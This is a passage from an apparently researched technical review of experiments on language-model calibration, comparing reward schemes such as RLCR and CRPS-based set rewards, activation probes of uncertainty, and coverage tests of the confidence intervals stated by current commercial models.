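RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on the six other datasets is about half that of the starting model, but it combines large errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the RLCR model got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30. It must have been underconfident, because confidence can't exceed 91% accuracy by more than 9 points. On SimpleQA, the hard factual questions, it got 12% right with an ECE of 0.34, so it must have been overconfident. The model was less confident on the harder questions, but its confidence dropped far less than its accuracy did.

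The starting model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.00, so RLCR made calibration much worse there. Even the correctness-only model had a lower ECE than RLCR, at 0.09, though Damani and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, since near-certainty happens to be about right on an easy dataset. RLCR did improve AUROC, from 0.62 for the starting model to 0.73, so its confidence scores were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, even though they were too low overall.

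Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, also found that training can improve how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones without correcting its overall level. They fixed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers in advance and trained only its stated uncertainty, so the model could not give wrong answers on purpose. With a squared-error reward, the ECE on trivia and similar factual questions fell from 0.42 to 0.16. On grade-school maths, which wasn't in the training data, the ECE stayed at about 0.33, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67. Asking the model without this training to reason step by step about its uncertainty gave a lower ECE on the maths problems, 0.22.

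Jenane and colleagues got much better results with a different target. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and used separate labelled data to convert this variation into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating that probability. The ECE was 0.07 on the factual questions and 0.03 on the maths problems. This target is a graded number for each question, rather than the 0 or 1 of a single right-or-wrong outcome. The result covers one model and one unfamiliar task, so it's uncertain how widely it applies.

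Zhang and colleagues trained the largest model in these experiments, with 32 billion parameters. In the CALIBER study, moving from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 30-billion-parameter one reduced RLCR's ECE on maths from 0.092 to 0.029, but on SimpleQA only from 0.55 to 0.44. Both models got about 5% of the SimpleQA questions right, so even the larger model's stated confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

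## Experiments that reward a set of answers

A trainer can teach a model the spread around a quantity, which RLCR doesn't do, by sampling several answers to the same question and scoring them together. Jungsoo Park and colleagues tried this in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. They also trained the same model on the same questions with an ordinary squared-error reward, and that comparison is the most direct test of the claim for numerical answers.

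### Scoring the samples together

The model answers each question $K$ times, giving the numbers $p_1, \dots, p_K$. If the true value is $y$, the reward for the whole set is the CRPS with its sign flipped:

$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|p_k - y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|p_k - p_l|$$

The first term is the samples' average distance from the true value, which on its own would pull every sample towards the same place. The second term is half the average distance between samples, so it rewards spread. Spread can't raise the reward above its maximum of zero, which is reached when every sample equals the true value.

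Suppose the truth is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The distances from the truth are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. The gaps between the answers are 1, 4 and 5, which add up to 20 when each is counted twice. Dividing by 18 gives 1.11, so the set scores −2 + 1.11 = −0.89.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each sample, so Park and colleagues reward each sample by how much the set's score falls when that sample is removed.

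| Sample | Score of the other two | Credit | Squared-error reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −4 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.36 | −1 |
| 8 | −1.25 | 0.36 | −9 |

The training algorithm makes a sample more likely if its reward is above the average for that question. Under squared error the average is −4.67, so 3 and 4 become more likely and 8 becomes less likely, even though 3 and 4 are both too low. Under the set reward the average is 0.28, so 4 and 8 become more likely and 3 becomes less likely. The set reward favors 8, a poor answer by itself, because it is the only sample above the truth.

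The formula slightly undervalues spread, because the double sum includes each sample's distance from itself, which is always zero. Park and colleagues calculate that this shrinks the second term by a factor of $(K-1)/K$ on average, and they consider the effect slight. It matters more for intervals than that suggests. Let $G$ be the true probability of a result below some threshold and $F$ the model's probability. The expected reward is then highest when

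$$F - \tfrac12 = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(G - \tfrac12\right)$$

as long as $F$ stays between 0 and 1. With the 12 samples per question that they used, the best model's 90% intervals would contain only 0.9 × 11/12, or 82.5%, of the outcomes. Dividing by $2K(K-1)$ instead of $2K^2$ would remove the bias.

### One model, three objectives

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It predicted the running time of programs for graphics chips, the peak memory use of Python programs, and three molecular properties. Park and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on the true values, reinforcement learning with squared error, and reinforcement learning with the set reward. For testing, they drew 32 samples per question and used their average as the point prediction.

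The table gives each method's typical error, followed by the spread (standard deviation) of its samples. The errors are mean absolute errors for the two programming tasks and root-mean-square errors for the molecules.

| Task | Error, supervised | Error, squared-error reward | Error, set reward | Spread, supervised | Spread, squared-error reward | Spread, set reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
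| Running time (ms) | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Peak memory (bytes) | 29,500 | 29,800 | 29,100 | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 |
| Solubility (log units) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 |
| Hydration energy (kcal/mol) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Lipophilicity (log units) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 |

The set reward gave the lowest error on all five tasks, though the difference on solubility was tiny. Squared-error training was about as accurate as supervised fine-tuning on most tasks, but its samples were less spread out on all five. On peak memory, it produced nearly the same number every time and missed the true value by about 30,000 bytes on average.

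Park and colleagues then rescaled each model's spread with the same recalibration procedure and checked its 90% intervals. Averaged over the five tasks, coverage was off by 15 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, 42 after squared-error training and 3 after training with the set reward. Coverage can't exceed 90% by more than 10 points, so the 42-point error must come mainly from intervals that were too narrow. The squared-error model's intervals must have contained only about half the true values.

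Unlike the released models compared earlier, the two reinforcement learning runs differed only in how they scored the samples, so the scoring must have caused the difference in their results. Neither run used human raters, yet the squared-error reward produced samples that were far too similar.

The squared-error reward came from an earlier paper, *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They trained small networks to write numbers digit by digit, first with the log loss and then with squared error, so their results compare the same network before and after the switch. The second stage cut the average error by about 3% across 100 prediction tasks. On a bike-rental dataset, it also more than halved the entropy of the network's predictions.

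The better accuracy may have justified some of that narrowing, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure coverage. They did compare how close each network's best sample came to the truth. The further-trained network came closer when each network drew one sample, but the original came closer when they drew many. They concluded that reinforcement learning tends to sharpen predictions too much and harms the uncertainty estimates learned earlier.

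### Intervals before recalibration

The coverage error of 0.03 depends on the recalibration. The spread of calibrated samples should roughly match the typical error of their average. On the three molecular tasks, the set-reward model's errors were three to eight times the spread of its samples, so the samples were still badly overconfident before recalibration.

Park and colleagues found similar evidence on the running-time task when they measured how often a question's 12 samples included values both above and below the true value. The set reward raised this share from 37.7% to 53.6%. If the samples and the true value came from the same distribution, the true value would be equally likely to take any of the 13 places when ranked with the samples, so there would be samples on both sides of it 11 times in 13, or about 85% of the time.

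The model trained with the set reward produced less varied samples than the supervised model on four of the five tasks. Its advantage was that the spread of its samples matched its errors more closely, with more variation on questions where its prediction was further off. Recalibration can widen all the intervals while keeping that pattern. When samples are nearly identical on every question, recalibration has little spread to rescale, which probably explains why the squared-error model's intervals stayed so poor.

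A developer could still get 90% coverage from the squared-error model by measuring its errors on other questions and putting an interval of the same width around every prediction. Coverage would be right on average, but the intervals would be as wide for easy questions as for hard ones. Training a separate calibrator on the questions themselves might do better. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing an external calibrator with training on proper scores, using the same data, model and amount of compute.

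The CRPS results are also less one-sided than the coverage figures. The set-reward model had the best CRPS (lower is better) on four tasks, but on running time it scored 0.339 against 0.307 for supervised fine-tuning. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult cases and report that the order reverses when they leave out the worst 2%. That is a weak defence, because a good predictive distribution should allow for occasional large misses.

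### Other ways to reward spread

A simpler remedy would be to keep squared error and add a bonus for variety. Park and colleagues tried bonuses for variance and for entropy. The variance bonus reduced the error on hydration energy from 2.561 to 2.388 but did not help with running time or solubility, and the entropy bonus made running-time predictions clearly worse. They reported only accuracy for these runs, so the bonuses might still have improved coverage.

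They also tested standard losses for whole distributions, including the log score of a bell curve and the percentile scores described earlier. Models trained with these losses almost always predicted less accurately than models trained with the squared-error reward. On hydration energy, for example, their errors ranged from 2.87 to 3.39, compared with 2.56 for the squared-error reward. This seems to suggest that training a model to predict a distribution can make it less accurate.

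But the comparison also changes what is trained. The squared-error reward trained the language model itself to write numbers, while the other losses trained an added output network. Elsewhere in the paper, an added network trained with squared error had an error of 3.46 on hydration energy, worse than all three distributional losses. Across the five tasks, the distributional losses beat that network in 14 of 15 comparisons. If the added networks were otherwise alike, using such a network caused the poor results, and scoring the distribution helped.

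The results still come from a small model on narrow tasks, with separate training for each task. Another experiment used an even smaller model, with half a billion parameters, on artificial data with a known distribution. The model trained with the set reward ranked the cases better than the other language-model methods did, but a group of networks designed for bell-curve predictions had lower errors. In the main experiments, the model also answered without reasoning first. When the researchers turned reasoning on for the solubility task, the set-reward model's error rose by more than a third.

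*GPU Forecasters* (2026) applies a related reward to a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model predicts a program's speedup by assigning a probability to each of several ranges. The reward combines a point for choosing the exact range with a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) term, which penalises probability in a neighbouring range less than probability far from the truth. Because the model writes out the distribution, a trainer can score each reply on its own.

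### Training a model to predict percentiles

Supervised training can also score a whole distribution. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the output layer of Mistral-7B with one that predicts 200 percentiles of a price. They trained it with the asymmetric percentile scores, whose sum over many evenly spaced levels approximates the CRPS. They trained another copy of the model to predict a single price, using squared error.

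The researchers trained both copies on listings for Amazon products, used cars and boats. They also built a baseline that uses the prices of similar listings as its predictive distribution. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between each percentile's nominal level and the share of true prices that fall below that percentile. Interval width is the average width of the 95% intervals as a multiple of the true price.

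| | Amazon products | Used cars | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, squared-error copy | 20.8% | 9.8% | 24.0% |
| Average error, percentile copy | 16.9% | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Calibration error, percentile copy | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| Calibration error, similar listings | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Interval width, percentile copy | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Interval width, similar listings | 6.12 | 2.64 | 7.87 |

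The squared-error copy has no calibration row because it gives only one number. The percentile copy was trained on the same listings, each with a single price, and learned a fairly well-calibrated distribution. The similar-listings method was better calibrated but much less informative, like the forecaster in the first section who knew only the climate. For a used car worth $10,000, the similar-listings method's 95% interval would be about $26,000 wide, compared with $2,000 for the percentile copy.

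Learning the distribution also made the point predictions more accurate. Vedula and colleagues suggest that the extra percentiles stop the model from fitting the median too closely to the training data, and that percentile scores are less sensitive to extreme prices. However, the percentile copy predicts a median, while the squared-error copy is trained to predict a mean. Gneiting's simulation showed that this choice can change which model scores better on a given error measure. Training a third copy to predict only the median would show how much the other percentiles helped.

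The percentiles come from a special output layer, so this method doesn't teach the model to write an interval in a reply. Vedula and colleagues also tested the method only on prices, and they acknowledge that some of the listings may have been in Mistral-7B's pretraining data.

### Several answers in one reply

When answers are in words, there is no distance between samples to reward. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to list several different answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. For a patient who is coughing up blood, one reply gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

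If the reply lists answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with confidences $q_1, \dots, q_K$, and $c_i$ is 1 when $a_i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

This method extends RLCR from one answer to several. In the earlier example, where A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, listing both with those probabilities as confidences gives an average reward of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Listing A with an answer that is certainly wrong gives an average of at most 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. The model can give the same reply every time and still express its uncertainty, because that reply contains the alternatives and their probabilities.

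Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers each for medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, HotpotQA questions with necessary paragraphs missing, and short programming tasks. The table compares the accuracy and calibration error of the first answer listed with those of models trained to give only one answer.

| Training | Diagnosis: accuracy | ECE | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Programming: accuracy | ECE |
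|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness-only | 50% | 0.34 | 19% | 0.48 | 29% | 0.56 |
| One answer, RLCR | 55% | 0.02 | 17% | 0.13 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness-only | 42% | 0.16 | 19% | 0.38 | 49% | 0.54 |
| Three answers with confidence reward | 43% | 0.01 | 19% | 0.31 | 48% | 0.37 |

On diagnosis, the confidence reward produced excellent calibration whether the model gave one answer or three. Training the model to give three answers made its first answer less accurate but its answers much more varied. Thirty replies from the one-answer model trained only for correctness contained about four different diagnoses on average, while ten replies from the three-answer version, also thirty answers, contained about eight. A three-answer reply used 57% as many tokens as three separate replies.

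The programming results are harder to interpret. Several different programs can be correct, so variety doesn't necessarily mean uncertainty. The one-answer model was also a weak baseline, with 29% accuracy. When the researchers asked the starting model for three programs, its first was correct 34% of the time.

On HotpotQA, the three-answer model was much worse calibrated than one-answer RLCR. The three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, so their confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%, but the model strongly tended to make them add up to exactly 100%. Lower confidences would have earned more reward, but reinforcement learning can reinforce only outputs the model produces, and Puri and colleagues found that exploration during training didn't overcome this tendency.

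They also asked the one-answer, correctness-only model to list three diagnoses, which it had not been trained to do. Nearly all its lists contained three different diagnoses. It scored 0.67 on their measure of correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.31 for the starting model and 0.79 for the model trained to give three. Training on single answers had left little variety in the model's repeated samples, but it could still name plausible alternatives when asked for a list.

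## Whether the uncertainty is missing or only unreported

In the diagnosis experiment, the model kept some of its uncertainty after training on single answers, but its samples did not show it. If this is generally true, the strongest version of the claim is false, and later training would only have to teach a model to report the uncertainty it already has.

Retraining a model to report calibrated confidence can help show whether its uncertainty was missing or only unreported. If a little training fixes the model's confidence, the earlier training probably just didn't reward it for reporting its uncertainty. But if the fix works only on questions like those used in the retraining, the model has probably learned how well it does on such questions, not how to judge its answers in general.

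### Confidence from fifty examples

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to get a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They had GPT-3 answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, calculated its accuracy on each type of problem, and fine-tuned it to state that accuracy as its confidence. These labels are crude, and Lin and colleagues point out that the same method might give 10 × 10 = 100 low confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

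They then tested the model on other kinds of problem against a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, set to the value that works best on the training problems. The repair transferred to questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where the model's Brier score was 0.22 and the baseline's was 0.34. On multiplication and division both scored about 0.15, so the repair gave no advantage there.

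GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated when, instead of fine-tuning it, the researchers put 50 examples in its prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Fifty examples are too few to teach a model which sums it tends to get wrong, so GPT-3 probably already held information about its chance of being right. But GPT-3 had never been trained only for correct answers, and that information might not survive such training.

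### Reading the spread before the number

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for a whole distribution over numbers in a model's internal activations. They gave the pretrained model Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and recorded its activations at the last comma, before it wrote the next number. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, and a first digit of 4 could start 4.1 or 4,100, so it wasn't obvious that the activations would already contain the number's size.

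For each series, the researchers also drew 100 samples of the next number. They then trained probes (here, small networks) to predict seven percentiles of those samples from the activations. The training used the asymmetric percentile scores described earlier. Each probe predicts the order of magnitude first and then the value at that scale, because otherwise errors on the largest numbers would dominate the training.

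On artificial series, the probes' 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. The results were similar for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a post-trained model, at 87% to 89%. Estimating a median with a probe took about 0.03 seconds, while generating a single number took 1.6 seconds.

However, these figures are the share of the model's own samples that fell inside the intervals. Piskorz and colleagues didn't report how often the intervals contained the true value. They did compare the probes' central predictions with the true next values, and found the predictions about as accurate as the average of the model's samples.

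A perfect probe of the squared-error model in the peak-memory experiment would output a spread of 0.002 bytes, although the model's average error was about 30,000 bytes. Getting the right interval width requires true outcomes. A developer could use them to train the probe or to apply a conformal correction, which sets the width from errors on past questions.

The probes also worked less well on unfamiliar data. On real series, such as airline passengers and births in the United States, coverage of the model's samples was 88.5% when the probe's training data included series from the same collections. It fell to 82.1% on collections that the probe hadn't seen, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the huge range of magnitudes in the real data. The model's samples had a spread in every case, so coverage fell because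 the probe failed to read that spread.

A model's activations can encode the spread of the numbers it might write next, so it is feasible to teach the model to state an interval that matches its samples. But if training has already made those samples too similar, the interval will be too narrow.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

To find out whether a model's activations contain information about the correctness of its answers, researchers have to train on targets that depend on the right answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Most of the models had been post-trained, and the rest were only pretrained.

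The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Yax and colleagues trained a weighted sum of the model's final activations, along with a small set of weights added inside the network, to predict this accuracy with the smallest squared error. They kept whole topics out of the training data, so a model might be trained on surgery and pharmacology and then tested on ophthalmology.

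Before training, the confidence percentages that the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the held-out topics (0.04). After training, confidence read directly from their activations had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the training, as Yax and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses two different measures of confidence.

A high correlation doesn't reveal what the models had learned to detect. They might have learned to recognise right answers, or only to recognise when their probabilities were concentrated on one option. Yax and colleagues call this concentration output consistency. For a question with $M$ options to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

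$$1 + \frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

which is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Three invented cases with four options show how accuracy and consistency can differ.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
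| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

The trained confidence should be near zero in the second case if it follows accuracy, but as high as in the first if it follows consistency. Yax and colleagues therefore compared its correlations with accuracy and consistency.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

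The held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems. They were multiplications by a single digit, and the training data included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. When the models trained on arithmetic faced science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency instead, so arithmetic itself wasn't the reason. Confidence also followed consistency more closely on individual questions that were further from the nearest training questions.

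The models learned to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they learned their accuracy on the individual training questions later, and that knowledge didn't extend to the held-out topics. In the early learning, the models seem to start reporting information they already had. The later learning looks more like memorisation, which helps only when similar questions come up again.

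The final activations determine the model's answer probabilities, so a reading taken there might just copy the consistency from the output. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a reading from the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so the signal is present well before the output. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency in the final activations. That difference almost disappeared in the middle of the network, and the average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

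### Why confident errors go undetected

In the table, consistency is 0.88 whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong, so no rule based on consistency alone can separate the two. Yax and colleagues argue that the model's internal signals may not separate them either. Training text contains false statements, and a model could hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. If so, it couldn't detect such errors without outside information.

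This limit doesn't come from rewarding single answers, since a model trained only with the log loss would face it too.

A model can still be calibrated when its consistency doesn't match its accuracy. If answers with a consistency of 0.88 are right 80% of the time, the model can state 80% confidence in all of them. But on a new subject, answers with the same consistency might be right only 50% of the time, and the model has no results to learn that from. Yax and colleagues mainly report correlations, which don't show how far the average confidence was from the average accuracy on each new subject.

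The finding is still a concern for training on correctness alone, because pointwise rewards tend to destroy the signal that transfers best, which is consistency. A model that had fully maximised such a reward would have a consistency of 1 on nearly every question, so its consistency would not indicate its chance of being right. Yax and colleagues didn't compare models before and after correctness-only training, so their study doesn't show how much of the signal is lost in practice. Some information remained in the experiments of Damani and colleagues, where a separate classifier could still partly sort a correctness-only model's right answers from its wrong ones.

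A direct test would be to train the same kind of probe on a model before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, then compare the two probes on unfamiliar topics. If the second probe did much worse, the training would have removed information about uncertainty, not just stopped the model from reporting it.

### When the training questions are too easy

Teaching a model to recognise its errors requires examples of those errors. If a model gets 99% of the available questions right, it can score well by stating 99% confidence every time, but that confidence will be too high on harder questions. Harder questions are expensive to write. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, put the cost of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at around $120,000 for a few hundred questions.

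Their solution was to weaken the model temporarily. They took 1,000 easy questions, which each of their three post-trained models answered with over 90% accuracy, and made the models worse at them using either dropout or unlearning. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network's attention layers. Unlearning trains the model in reverse, so that it becomes less likely to give the right answers to chosen questions. They trained a simple probe to predict from the weakened model's activations whether its answer was right, then applied the probe to the original model on much harder questions.

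The table shows results for probes that read the activations after the model has answered. The constant forecast, calculated here for comparison, gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that test.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Brier, ordinary probe | Brier, dropout probe | Brier, constant forecast | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, dropout probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
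| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 12B | 32% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Dropout improved the Brier score in all six cases. When the probes that read the activations before the answer are included, dropout improved the score in 11 of 12 cases and unlearning in 10 of 12. Most of the improvement came from better calibration. Discrimination got worse in 6 of the 12 cases with dropout and in 8 with unlearning. The method therefore makes the probe less confident on hard questions but no better at picking out the wrong answers.

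The constant forecast still beats the dropout probe in four of the six rows. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the constant forecast requires knowing the model's accuracy on the hard test in advance, and Hager and colleagues designed their method for developers who don't know it. But it shows that the probes were far from fully fixing the problem.

On an easy test of school science, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six cases. Phi-4 got 98% of the questions right, but the calibration error of its before-answer probe rose from 0.07 to 0.27 because the probe had become underconfident. Part of the gain from dropout on hard questions must therefore come from lowering confidence in general. Unlearning did less harm on the easy test.

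The ordinary probes may be more informative about what information post-trained models contain. They were trained almost entirely on questions that the models answered correctly, and the probes' confidence estimates on hard questions were far too high. Yet on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, their AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.74 once the model had written its answer. On GPQA it was lower, and for Gemma it was no better than chance. So on one of the two hard tests, post-trained models contained a moderately useful signal about which answers were wrong, and the probes mainly needed recalibrating.

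Hager and colleagues also found that probes trained on ambiguous or unanswerable questions didn't learn to recognise when the model lacked knowledge. Teaching a model to say that a question has no knowable answer apparently doesn't teach it to say when it lacks the answer itself.

### Restoring the ability to sample

A probe can detect uncertainty that never reaches the user. For a model's sampled answers to show that uncertainty, the model has to be able to give different answers in chosen proportions, which post-trained models usually can't do. Baldelli and colleagues fixed this in their 12 models by fine-tuning them on requests for random numbers, as the first section described. Their method also tests the theory of next-token training.

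Baldelli and colleagues compared two kinds of training target. Soft targets give the model the correct probability of every possible next token at each point in the number. Hard targets are single numbers drawn at random from the requested distribution, which the model learns with the ordinary log loss. A single hard target contains no information about spread, but the models learned the spread from many draws. When both methods used the same number of updates, their results were statistically indistinguishable. This supports the earlier argument that a model can learn a distribution from single answers if the training scores its probabilities.

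The soft-target version of the repair took only 189 updates to a small set of added weights. It worked even on a distribution with four separate peaks, although no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. Changing the temperature of the original models didn't achieve the same result, since no single setting produced both valid numbers and a good match to the requested distribution.

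Some of the benefit carried over to ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 102 requests for things like a random city or animal. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%. The share rose significantly for eight of the 12 models and fell for three of the smallest. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it rose from 36% to 73%, but the model's score on a test that rewards both variety and quality fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

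Transfer was weaker when the distribution was only one part of a larger task. In one test, the models had to write medical multiple-choice questions and spread the right answers evenly among A, B, C and D. Most models balanced the positions better after fine-tuning, but seven of them also produced fewer usable questions when fine-tuned with soft targets.

These results count against the idea that post-training permanently destroys a model's ability to vary its answers. But every training prompt named the distribution and its parameters, so a model could learn to sample perfectly from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 without learning whether 2 is the right standard deviation for a forecast of next year's silver deficit. A test of that would ask the fine-tuned models to estimate real quantities and check whether the spread of their samples matched the size of their errors better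 than it did before fine-tuning.

The repair also lowered scores on grade-school maths substantially on average. On a combined score from five general tests, most of the smaller models got worse and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets, but Qwen3-14B improved from 0.68 to 0.72. With soft targets, the log loss on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for 11 of the 12 models, so the training hadn't simply flattened every probability. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the format of the examples may explain the lower scores. Each example was a bare number with no reasoning before it, which may have taught the models to reason less on problems that need it.

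## Tests of the intervals that current models state

Most of the experiments so far used open models, which researchers could retrain or look inside. Companies rarely allow that with commercial models, but anyone can ask such a model for ranges with a stated chance of containing the true value, then count how often they contain it.

### Asking for more certainty

Epstein and colleagues took their order-of-magnitude puzzles from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One puzzle is to estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the expected answer is 10¹³. The researchers told each model to act as a careful estimator, reason briefly and finish with an interval whose ends were whole-number powers of ten. They requested four levels of confidence, from 90% to 99.8%, and tested the intervals on 500 puzzles. Their main models were small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and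 xAI. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time, and coverage stayed about the same whichever level the researchers requested.

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) found the same thing at lower levels. They asked two older OpenAI models nearly 7,000 questions with numerical answers, taken from tests of finance, medicine and general knowledge. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, and the table shows how often its intervals contained the answer.

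| Confidence requested | Order-of-magnitude puzzles | Finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | – | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | – | 16% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | – | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 63% | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 59% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| 99% | 64% | – | – | – |

If tested only on 60% intervals, GPT-4o-mini would seem perfectly calibrated on medicine and slightly underconfident on general knowledge, but at 95% it looks badly overconfident. The width of its intervals varied with how much it knew about the question but did not correlate with the confidence level requested in the prompt. Bahaj and colleagues suggest that the models either don't understand what a confidence level means or can't adjust their confidence on instruction.

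On the puzzles, the intervals are too narrow, and some are so far from the answer that the estimate in the middle is wrong too. GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals missed 36% of the answers, and its Winkler score averaged 238 points. At the 99% level, the score adds 200 points for every power of ten by which an interval misses, so the misses averaged roughly three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000, although a few enormous errors may account for much of that.

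### Forecasts of figures in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko tested newer and larger models on their 1,000 forecasting questions. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the test included only models whose documented knowledge cutoff was before that period. In the main version, each model could search an archive of about 320,000 news articles before giving a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval. The prompt included advice to give wide intervals if the search found nothing relevant.

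None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would be about three quarters as wide as they should be, and DeepSeek v3.2's about half.

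Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, though some gains were small. GPT-5.4's coverage was less than a point higher than GPT-5.1's, and GPT-5.1 had the better Winkler score because its intervals were narrower.

Unlike GPT-4o-mini, these models gave wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level. But when Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of them for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the intervals widened too little, so coverage fell further below the requested level each time. When the prompt didn't state a level, coverage dropped from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who ask a model for "a range" are therefore likely to get a narrower one than if they had asked for a 90% interval.

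All 11 models also gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where their estimates were further off, so the widths contained some information about the likely error, although much more for some models than for others. Coverage was worst for very large quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Even a calibrated forecaster would show some decline, because the largest true values include more of the outcomes that turned out surprisingly high.

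### Estimates of population statistics

Coverage was much lower in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, which asked 11 models for 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. One question asked what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers chose statistics that published sources were unlikely to state outright, and calculated the true values from survey data and other records. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

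Both this test and the forecasting test included Claude Opus 4.5. Its 95% intervals covered 43% of the population statistics, while its 90% intervals covered between 65% and 73% of the news forecasts, depending on how long it reasoned. A model's level of overconfidence therefore varies, so a single benchmark result can't establish it.

Poor central estimates also explain some of the misses here. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%, so widening an interval around 18% by a few points would not make it reach 40%.

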